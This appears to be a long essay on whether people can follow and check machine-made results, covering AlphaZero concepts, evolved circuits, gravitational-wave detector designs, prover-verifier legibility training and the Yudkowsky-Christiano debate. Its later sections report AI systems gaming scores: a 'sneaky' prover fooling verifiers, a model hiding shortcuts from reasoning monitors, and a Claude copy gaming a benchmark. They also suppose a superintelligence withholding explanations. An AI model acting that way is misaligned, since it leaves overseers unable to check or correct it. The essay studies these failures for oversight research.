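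Mathematicians have overcome a smaller version of this problem before. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a nearly complete proof that the general fifth-degree equation cannot be solved in radicals. It took up 500 pages, and other mathematicians mostly ignored it. In 1824 Abel proved the theorem in six pages, and Galois later supplied the framework that students learn today. If number theorists find a similar framework for the Riemann hypothesis, a shorter proof that people can follow may replace the first one.

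But they may not be the ones who find it. Claude helped write the shorter Lean proof and most of the guides. Within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom extended the method to further families of functions, subject to three published theorems. Extending a method is normally good evidence that somebody understands it, but this is less clear when AI does much of the work. It would be better evidence if a number theorist could predict, without asking a machine, which other problems the method should solve and where it would fail.

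AI systems may also produce proofs faster than people can digest them. Tao expects proofs to go from scarce to abundant, with a backlog at every stage that depends on human attention.

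## Can experts learn from superhuman play and machine-made designs?

Machines also outdo experts at tasks that don't involve proofs, such as playing chess or designing chips that handle radio signals. People can check that a program wins by playing against it, and that a chip works better than earlier ones by measuring it. They have learned much more about why some of these results work than about others, partly because some teams tried much harder to find out. None of these machines is a superintelligence, since each does only one kind of task, but each found something that experts in its field had missed.

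### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players had learned to avoid such moves early in the game because they let the opponent take secure territory along the side. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, and it estimated about a one in ten thousand chance that a person would play there. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game.

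Go players can now roughly explain the move, which gives up territory at the side in exchange for influence over the centre. Professionals have also adopted other ideas from Go programs. They now routinely invade a corner in the first few moves, which teachers used to discourage. But players can copy a move without understanding it, and someone who has only memorised the invasion will also play it where it is bad. To find out whether experts have understood a machine's idea, somebody has to test them on positions they haven't seen.

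### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues ran such a test in chess (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that looks ahead.

AlphaZero never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in its network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They represented each concept as a list of numbers, *v*, that gives any position a score based on the activity it causes in the network. They found and selected concepts in four steps:

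1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. The program must have learned whatever separated these versions late in its training, so it was unlikely to be simple.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. Let *z_t*⁺ be the network's activity after *t* moves of the chosen line and *z_t*⁻ its activity after *t* moves of a worse one. They looked for a *v* that gave the chosen line the higher score, *v*·*z_t*⁺, at every step. To keep *v* simple, they made the sum of the sizes of its entries as small as possible. For plans that work by preventing something, the chosen line had to have the lower score.
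3. They tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and then tried others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They tested whether the concept was new by trying to reconstruct *v* from patterns of network activity, taken either from AlphaZero's games or from grandmasters' games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

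Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived. "New" here means that grandmasters' games don't reflect the concept well, though some grandmasters may have thought of it.

Four grandmasters, who all hold or have held world championship titles, then studied three or four concepts each. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best lines, but without an explanation in words or a name for the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

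| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for a score of 7 out of 16.) They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did worse on two and stayed the same on three. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because thirteen whole-number changes with this pattern would normally give one of at least 0.3. The larger error makes the result a good deal less certain.

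The experiment also had no control group. When the researchers taught the student programs, they compared the chosen positions with random ones from AlphaZero's games and found that the random ones helped much less, but they didn't make the same comparison with people. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to look for strange moves in general, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept.

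The players' comments and the puzzles show more about what the players understood. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, then retreated it to e3 after Black attacked it by pushing a pawn to h6. Each side has spent one extra move, but Black's king is now a little less safe. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This is normally a bad trade, but here White comes out better because Black's pawn is on h6. White would be lost if the pawn weren't there. A good player can follow this reasoning. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

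But even Schut and colleagues couldn't say exactly what this puzzle has in common with another for the same concept, in which White prepares to push a pawn in front of its own king. They describe the concept as using tactics that exploit the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, which would fit a lot of good chess. People could follow the individual plans, and perhaps learned to find similar ones, but nobody has put the general idea into words. This is not unique to ideas from machines, since grandmasters know many things about chess that they would struggle to explain.

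Some networks' concepts may be harder to match with human ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". That may be true, but the deeper layers also have to select a move, and could be dropping information the network no longer needs.

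### A circuit that evolved

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced a circuit that he couldn't fully explain. He used a chip made of small cells that a computer can reconnect. A program tried many random arrangements on the chip itself, measured how well each did the task, and made new arrangements by combining and altering the best. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson describes the circuit as highly efficient and attributes this to letting the search go beyond conventional design methods.

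Thompson's circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. An engineer would normally include a clock so that the circuit could time the waves. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) reports that after thousands of generations, the circuit did the task without a clock or any parts outside the chip. Some cells looked useless, and a few had no connected path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. They may have influenced the other cells through the power supply or weak electromagnetic effects, which designers of digital chips try to suppress.

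No intelligence understood Thompson's circuit better than he did, although the circuit is often treated as an example of alien intelligence. The program that produced it kept whatever designs scored well and contained no explanation of why they worked.

The circuit also shows a practical disadvantage of not understanding a design. Anyone could check that it worked by feeding it the two tones. But an engineer who doesn't know which physical effects it depends on has to test the same arrangement on another chip, or on the same chip when it gets hot, to find out whether it will work there.

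### Chips that "humans cannot really understand"

Kaushik Sengupta's team at Princeton designs chips for wireless communication, which filter, split and transmit very high-frequency signals. Engineers usually assemble these chips from parts with well-known behaviour. Sengupta's team instead specifies what the finished chip should do, and a program searches for a layout that does it. According to Live Science, the program treats each chip as a single object rather than a combination of standard parts. A neural network predicts how each candidate layout will behave, and an evolutionary algorithm uses the predictions to produce better candidates.

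The layouts look random. The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes Sengupta as saying, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." According to Princeton University (2025), the layouts are often counterintuitive but outperform traditional chips, and the team has manufactured some of them to confirm that they work.

The designers understand a good deal about these chips, so that remark is weaker support for the unintelligibility claim than it sounds. They chose what each chip should do, they know the laws of electromagnetism that govern it, and with enough computing time they could calculate the currents at any point in the layout. They lack the kind of account an engineer can give of an ordinary chip, in which one part filters the signal and another splits it. A layout that a program optimised as a whole may have no such parts, and then the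 calculation might be the shortest explanation there is. Or the layout might have a simpler explanation that nobody has looked for, because an engineer with a working chip has little reason to spend months finding out why it works.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

Physicists spent months studying a program's designs for gravitational-wave detectors. These instruments measure tiny ripples in space-time from events such as black-hole collisions. LIGO consists of two US detectors, each of which sends laser light along two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the relative length of the arms by less than the width of a proton, which affects the light when the two beams meet.

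*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari 2023, published in a physics journal in 2025) describes how a program called Urania searched for better detector layouts. Just ten mirrors and beamsplitters (partial mirrors that divide a beam) can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers simulated a grid full of adjustable parts. Making a mirror completely transparent has the same effect as removing it, so Urania could move from one layout to another by gradually changing the settings. It ran a thousand searches at a time, removed parts that made no difference, and used about 1.5 million processor-hours in all.

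The researchers compared the results with Voyager, a planned upgrade to LIGO. They first optimised more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target, so that Urania could beat it only by finding a better layout.

| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Better designs found | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of source | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times |
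| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times |

These add up to 59 designs, although the paper's text gives the total as 50. The average gains are smaller, such as 1.6 times for supernovae. For neutron stars, the average gain is 4.1 times, which could let a detector observe almost 70 times as many events because the volume of space it covers grows with the cube of its sensitivity.

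All these gains come from simulations, and the researchers had to prevent Urania from exploiting gaps in them. When they tested sensitivity at too few frequencies, Urania produced designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies. Some of the simplified designs also had far too much noise from heat in their mirrors, so the researchers had to optimise them again with longer distances between the mirrors.

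### What the physicists worked out

LIGO physicist Rana Adhikari, one of the three researchers, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". The team simplified the most promising designs by removing parts, shortening distances and optimising what was left. They then explained three in detail.

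LIGO splits one laser beam between its two arms, but most of the designs they studied send a separate beam into each arm and combine the beams at the corner of the L. Two beams then leave the corner. If the lasers are exactly out of step, the laser light has opposite signs in these two beams, while the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign in both. A mirror across one exit reflects that beam back, so that at the other exit the laser light cancels and the signal adds up. This arrangement responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO's does, but it can use two 36-watt lasers where Voyager needs one 152-watt laser.

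The supernova design uses mirrors that weigh only ten grams, so light pushes them noticeably. To find out what this push contributed, the researchers repeated the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot move. They found that the push makes the signal about a thousand times stronger while adding only a little noise. Physicists already knew about this effect, called an optical spring, but had not used it in this way.

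The design for neutron-star mergers was the least intuitive of the three. The researchers simplified it even though this halved its sensitivity, which would reduce the volume of space it could observe by a factor of eight. So the version they explained is not the best one Urania found, and the original's extra sensitivity remains partly unexplained.

There is some doubt even about why the design for many kinds of source works. The paper explains it mainly by a three-kilometre cavity that filters the light on its way out and uses correlations in the light's noise. Adhikari's team thinks this is probably based on a principle that Russian physicists identified decades ago but nobody had pursued experimentally. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's group, instead attributes the performance to an internal arrangement of mirrors that compensates for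 how the arms treat different frequencies. Both explanations might be partly right, but the difference suggests that the physicists have not completely settled the question.

A smaller design from Krenn's group has passed every test so far. His student Sören Arlt used a program to look for a new way to entangle two particles of light that had never met, so that they share a single quantum state. The program's design looked so unfamiliar that Krenn was convinced it was wrong. But it used an idea from another area of optics and was simpler than the standard method from 1993. The group confirmed the design mathematically, and in December 2024 a team in China reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

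### Does the unexplained part shrink?

People have got further with some of these products than with others:

| Product | Use | Check | Follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Players can copy the idea | AlphaGo won the game | Roughly, in hindsight |
| AlphaZero's concepts | Grandmasters found more of its moves | Compare moves with AlphaZero's | Individual plans, but not the general idea in words |
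| Thompson's circuit | It worked on his chip | Play it the two tones | Only partly |
| Princeton's chips | The team has made working ones | Measure the finished chip | Not according to their lead designer |
| Entanglement experiment | A team has built it | Mathematics and experiment | Yes |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | Nobody has built one | Simulation only | Three in detail, though not completely |

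The detectors reverse the history of aspirin, since physicists understand a good deal about instruments that nobody can yet use.

Experts who made a serious effort to understand something a machine had produced usually succeeded at least in part, and sometimes they could then use the idea elsewhere. According to Scientific American, Krenn's team needed days or even weeks to interpret the output of his early program MELVIN. Once they understood one of its solutions, they could generalise it immediately. They could read the output of its successor, THESEUS, almost at once. Their understanding improved partly because they had built a program whose results were easier to read.

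But researchers still don't understand some of what machines have designed, despite a serious effort. A press release about the detectors, which Nanowerk (2025) republished, says that many of Urania's tricks are "still completely alien" to the researchers. They have put all the designs online, hoping other physicists will find new techniques in them.

Searches are also getting faster. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, trained a neural network to stand in for the slow physics simulator and used the simulator only to check promising designs. Within hours, their method found better designs than direct search had found in five days. Other researchers have since extended the approach. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) presents a program that designs detectors within limits people set,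 and *ADAPT for Science* (2026) applies a team of AI agents to detector design. Adhikari's team took months to understand what Urania was doing, so unexplained designs may pile up, much as Tao expects proofs to.

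## Could a more capable mind explain itself, and would it?

Adhikari's team needed months to understand Urania's detectors, partly because Urania could not explain its designs. A superintelligence could presumably talk. If it taught people about its products as fast as it made them, unexplained products would not have to accumulate. Adults can ask questions and follow the answers, so their understanding would depend largely on how well the superintelligence teaches and whether it wants them to understand.

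### Would a superior mind be a good teacher?

People who know a subject well can often teach it better because they can see why a pupil made a mistake. Suppose a child says 52 − 38 is 26. The child has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. A teacher who realises this can set 52 − 48 next. The child's method gives 16, but counting up from 48 to 52 gives 4, so the child can see that the method is wrong. A teacher who noticed only the wrong answer might just repeat the rule for borrowing.

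A superintelligence could diagnose mistakes like this in far more subjects, without ever running out of patience. It would need theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes. Language models already have some of this ability, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that reasoning makes it more robust. A superintelligence could also choose examples well. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas seem to have learned something from well-chosen positions without any explanation.

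But experts can also be poor teachers. They may have forgotten what it was like not to know something, and a superintelligence might never have been in its pupils' position. It might also have Vinge's problem of not knowing where its own best ideas came from.

Even a good teacher usually has to simplify, and Yampolskiy is right that a short explanation of a complicated decision leaves something out. Doctors sometimes tell patients that aspirin "thins the blood", when it actually makes the cells that form clots less likely to stick together. The simple version is good enough to explain why a cut bleeds for longer, but a patient who took it literally might think that drinking less water would cancel the effect. Patients who ask will get a better explanation, but they have to think to ask. People given a simple explanation of something a superintelligence made might not know which questions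 it would lead them to answer wrongly.

### New words for machine concepts

People often avoid long explanations by inventing words. A chess player says "fork" instead of describing the double attack each time. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes that people do the same for the concepts AI systems use. It assumes that machines have some concepts people lack, and that even a familiar label such as "sentiment" may mean something slightly different in a machine. A new word would remind people of the difference. To be useful, the word would have to be general enough to apply in many situations, but not so general that it applied to everything.

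They accept that existing words may be able to describe any machine concept, if the description is long enough. But nobody could easily discuss housing if they had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. Their proposal is therefore closer to the middle view than to cognitive closure, because new words would mainly shorten descriptions. They also acknowledge that pupils can learn only concepts close to what they already know, and that naming a concept doesn't make anyone understand it. In Carey's account of counting, children memorise "seven" long before they know what it means.

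Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers put the new word into requests and adjust only its list until the model tends to give the kind of answer they want. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

They tried three such words on Gemma, a small model made by Google:

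- *Length.* Gemma never managed to write answers of a requested length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, on the test questions. It did so much more often when a new word replaced "ensure" in the request.
- *Variety.* When Gemma had to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, it strongly favoured 5 and 7. After 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having found the right number, whereas random guessing has a 69% chance after ten. A new word for variety made success much more likely.
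- *Quality.* Gemma wrote several answers to each request and rated them, and the researchers trained a word on its best- and worst-rated answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused on safety grounds. Gemma's average ratings for the two kinds of answer were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

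In the length and variety experiments, a machine was taught something that people already understood. Only the quality experiment was designed to learn a concept from the machine, and it showed little beyond Gemma's tendency to rate enthusiastic writing highly and refusals poorly.

### Can a model describe what it has learned?

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for Gemma on sample answers, without definitions, and then asked it what the words meant. Gemma still came up with "like a digital shrug" to describe the effect of one word, which made it give bad answers on purpose.

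A plausible definition can be wrong, so the researchers replaced each new word with Gemma's description of it and checked whether Gemma behaved the same way. In the table, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the sample answers.

| What the word meant | New word | Gemma's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flatter the user | 103% | 100% | 33% |
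| Use the word "like" a lot | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Write a long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions mostly worked, which is an encouraging sign that a machine could explain its concepts. The exception was the habit of saying "like". Gemma had learned it completely, but its description reproduced only about a third of the effect. The researchers chose all seven concepts and already understood them, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model could describe a concept that was new to people.

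Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. The synonym made no sense to people, but when the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. Both models come from Google and may have learned from similar data, so other companies' models might not react the same way. But the case shows that an explanation can pass a test on machines without helping people understand.

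### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can also reward a model for *legibility*, meaning how easily people can follow and check what it writes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions. A small model, the verifier, gave each solution *z* to a problem *x* a score *v*(*x*, *z*) between 0 and 1. Ideally, the two would meet two conditions:

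- *Completeness:* for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and gets a score of 1.
- *Soundness:* any incorrect solution gets a score of 0, even if a prover of the same kind wrote it to fool the verifier.

Real models can only approximate this. The researchers trained them in rounds:

1. The prover writes correct and incorrect solutions to problems with known answers.
2. The verifier learns to tell them apart. In the main experiment, it had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its original training.
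3. The prover practises two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start another round, so tricks that worked before tend to stop working.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover worked out Shawna's age correctly but then claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it had made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which made her father 75. A reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss this mistake.

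For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained provers. The prover trained through the game gained about half as much accuracy, but people could judge its solutions as well as before. The researchers call the lost accuracy a *legibility tax*. A later paper puts the accuracy of the game-trained prover at 60% and that of the other at 80%.

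Surprisingly, writing for a small model also helped people. But those people were checking school mathematics that most adults could do themselves. The training also depended on known answers, which nobody would have for a superintelligence's new medicine.

The size gap between prover and verifier also mattered. With a verifier ten times smaller than the main one, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues say that better settings might have fixed both problems, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check solutions at all. If so, a superintelligence might have to explain its work through a series of minds of intermediate ability.

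### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem and another could explain the solution, so that the solver would not have to write legibly. Kim and Lee tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). They trained a solver only to be correct, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions, keeping the same answers, so that a smaller model could check them. If the solver was wrong, the translator lost reward for being unusually convincing.

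| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained as in the 2024 game | 22.3% |

The legibility tax almost disappeared, but the single prover did unusually badly here. Kim and Lee think this may be partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. They also ran no tests with people, so the solutions may be no easier for people to check. Their verifier was only about five times smaller than the other models.

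Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver. The translator could therefore replace the solver's reasoning with a completely different argument. That is fine for a mathematics problem, where any valid argument will do, but more worrying when people want to know what a machine is trying to achieve. If a superintelligence puts a coat hook on a particular wall, an explanation of how coat hooks work could be accurate and easy to check without helping anyone find out why the hook is there.

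### Convincing without being right

Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded a prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answers were correct. Against some verifiers, the prover's scores rose while its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifiers on these solutions generally made them harder to fool. But people who judged solutions from successive rounds showed no significant improvement.

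People also became worse at recognising the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions as training went on. Both results with people come from pilot studies that the researchers say had design flaws, so they are weak evidence. But they fit the overconfidence of the children guided through using a crayon carver, and suggest that asking pupils how well they understood is a poor test of a teacher.

### When the written reasoning leaves something out

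Many AI systems now write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text accurately records how a system reached its answer, researchers can add a hint to the question, see whether the hint changes the answer, and then check whether the reasoning mentions it. *TRACE* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that models' reasoning can misreport what drove an answer, and that models trained to reason usually do not mention the hints they used.

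Training can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

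Anyone monitoring only the model's written reasoning would have thought it was taking far fewer shortcuts. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The effect might differ in size in other models.

Reasoning can also become harder to read without being deliberately hidden. The text from OpenAI's prover gradually became unintelligible because its training rewarded only correctness, not clear writing, and researchers have noticed other trained models using ordinary words in peculiar ways. Some reasoning may never appear as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth. Roughly, such a model repeats part of its internal calculation before it writes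 the next word, so more of the work happens in numbers that people can't read directly.

### Why a superintelligence might not explain

A superintelligence might fail to explain a product because it can't, because nobody asked it to, or because it gains by keeping people ignorant.

If a more capable mind can't explain itself, asking more firmly won't help. Thompson's search program contained no explanation of why his circuit worked. Pressing a mind that works mostly by intuition might even do harm, because it could make up a reason, as people sometimes do for their own decisions.

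If an explanation is missing because nobody asked for one, the simple solution is to ask. Alpöge didn't try to produce a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Sengupta's team had little reason to find out why its chips worked. But a company that insisted on good explanations might have to accept less accurate answers or slower progress, and could lose business to a competitor that didn't insist on them.

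A superintelligence that gains from people's ignorance is the hardest to deal with. It might withhold an explanation to keep people dependent on it, much as a company keeps a recipe secret, or to hide an effect that would make them reject the product. It wouldn't need a plan to deceive anyone, and neither did the sneaky prover or the model in Google's training run, because their training gave higher rewards to misleading or incomplete accounts. But rewards can also favour honest explanations. If people refused to use important products until independent experts understood them, a superintelligence that wanted its products used would have a reason to explain how they work.

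Competing explanations might also help. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Julian Michael's team, in which people judged answers more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who was misleading half the time. But they also cite a 2022 study by Alicia Parrish's team, in which debates between people did not help readers who had little time. Debate would be even less useful if both debaters gained from hiding the same thing.

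A person who is told that a product is too complicated to explain can't tell whether the system is unable to explain it or unwilling to. People could ask a separately built system that is no more capable to teach them how the product works. If it succeeds, the first system could probably have done so too. They could also reward the first system according to how well the people it teaches predict what a changed version of the product will do. If its lessons suddenly improve, it probably hadn't been trying, but if they don't, people still won't know whether it is unable to explain the product or is hiding something.

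## What outputs nobody can follow mean for catastrophic risk

People who can't understand a product still have to decide whether to use it. Doctors began prescribing aspirin without knowing how it worked. If it had proved harmful, some patients would have suffered, but doctors could have stopped prescribing it. A superintelligence's products might be so powerful that nobody could reverse the first mistake, so people would want to know the products were safe before using them. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagree about whether people could know this.

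### Yudkowsky's argument against checking first

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky considers plans powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI, for example by preventing anyone from building an uncontrollable superintelligence. He calls carrying out such a plan a *pivotal act*. His argument that people couldn't safely check the plan first goes roughly like this:

1. People don't know how to perform a pivotal act today, so an AI would have to work out the plan.
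2. The plan would depend on something the AI knew and people didn't, if only that these actions lead to this result.
3. The actions would have their effects in the real world, which people only partly understand.
4. So people couldn't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do.
5. So they couldn't confirm that it was safe before carrying it out.

Yudkowsky adds that people could fully understand the effects of an AI's plans in advance only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field. They couldn't be sure even of a plan from an equally clever person who was trying to fool them. A plan can also affect the people checking it. Human minds are subject to illusions and hypnosis, and a superintelligence might write a plan that persuaded its readers for reasons they wouldn't recognise.

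This argument requires only strong cognitive uncontainability, which is the position of the household with the air conditioner sketch. The products don't have to be ones that people could never understand, because understanding the plan ten years after carrying it out would be too late.

The last step of Yudkowsky's argument needs more support. People approve new bridges and vaccines without knowing everything they will do, because ruling out a disaster usually takes less knowledge than predicting every effect. A gardener can't predict where each leaf will fall but knows that pruning a rose won't flood the house. But this confidence depends on nobody having searched for a way to make pruning cause a flood, so the argument is strongest when people have reason to doubt the planner's motives.

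### Christiano's reply

Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, called Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience, checking is much easier than inventing in almost every area of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Physicists who could never have invented general relativity can tell that it explains what they observe. An engineer can test a graphics chip by running programs on it, which is far easier than designing one. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay by someone who disagrees with him, suggests that most of their disagreement about AI stems from different views on how easy checking is.

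Critics reply that flaws can be hard to see, especially for people who don't know what to look for. A customer who orders an app can tell that the buttons work but may not think to check whether a stranger could read the database. Experts miss flaws too. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years, and he wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

Christiano's answer to deliberate deception is that someone who tries hard to make a chip that experts will consider useful will usually make a useful one. Making a chip that only looks useful is possible but harder, and if somebody points out what is wrong with it, experts should find the argument fairly easy to recognise. That is reasonable for a chip, though it relies on somebody finding the flaw and wanting to point it out.

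The number of attempts the maker gets also matters. Suppose a check wrongly passes one harmful design in a thousand. It will almost certainly catch a single harmful design submitted by accident. But a maker who wants a harmful design approved, and can predict the check's results, could try 5,000 designs in private, with a 99% chance of finding one that passes. This kind of failure can also happen without any intent to deceive. When Adhikari's team tested sensitivity at too few frequencies, Urania found detectors that were good at exactly those frequencies.

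Some researchers hope to make AI safe by using AI to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues that this is promising partly because evaluating work is easier than producing it, including in alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a trial of this approach, in which the task was to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. In a week, two people closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. Nine copies of Claude then closed 97% of it in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

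The researchers could still follow what the copies had done, and a single score measured success. But one copy tried to game the score by telling the strong model to ignore its teacher and always choose the most common answer. The researchers noticed and disqualified the result. The best legitimate method worked on some new tasks but made no significant difference to one of Anthropic's commercial models. Anthropic warns that later ideas could become so hard to verify that they amount to "alien science", and that the main bottleneck could shift from having ideas to checking them.

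The trial supports Christiano's view for problems that have a reliable score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, report that automated researchers also significantly reduced ten kinds of failure that public tests can measure, such as deception and flattery. But they acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether such work makes AI safer overall.

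### Proofs, programs and medicines

How far people can check something they don't understand depends on what it is, and a formal proof is the best case. Lean's kernel is small enough for people to inspect and can check a proof of any length, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. In November 2026, it checked an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

But the kernel confirms only that the stated theorem follows from the axioms. Suppose an AI designs a bridge and proves that it will carry 40 tonnes. The proof has to be about a mathematical model of the bridge, so if the model leaves out wind, the theorem can be true and the bridge can still fall down. People would have to notice for themselves that they had asked for the wrong theorem.

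Software is harder to check because people usually test it on examples instead of proving that it always works. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years. If the program fails on only one of them, ordinary tests will almost certainly miss it.

Reviewers can do better by reading the code and looking for likely mistakes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own software. With a small fraction of the computing that went into writing the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems that people had already confirmed. This is good evidence for Christiano's view. But with less computing, the reviewer's performance dropped faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test also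 couldn't count flaws that nobody had found yet.

A new drug is harder still to check, because some of its harms may appear only when many people use it for a long time. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that a trial of 3,000 patients will include no cases. Aspirin had been on sale for about eighty years before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children. A longer trial could catch more delayed effects, but even a two-year trial would miss harm that takes twenty years to appear.

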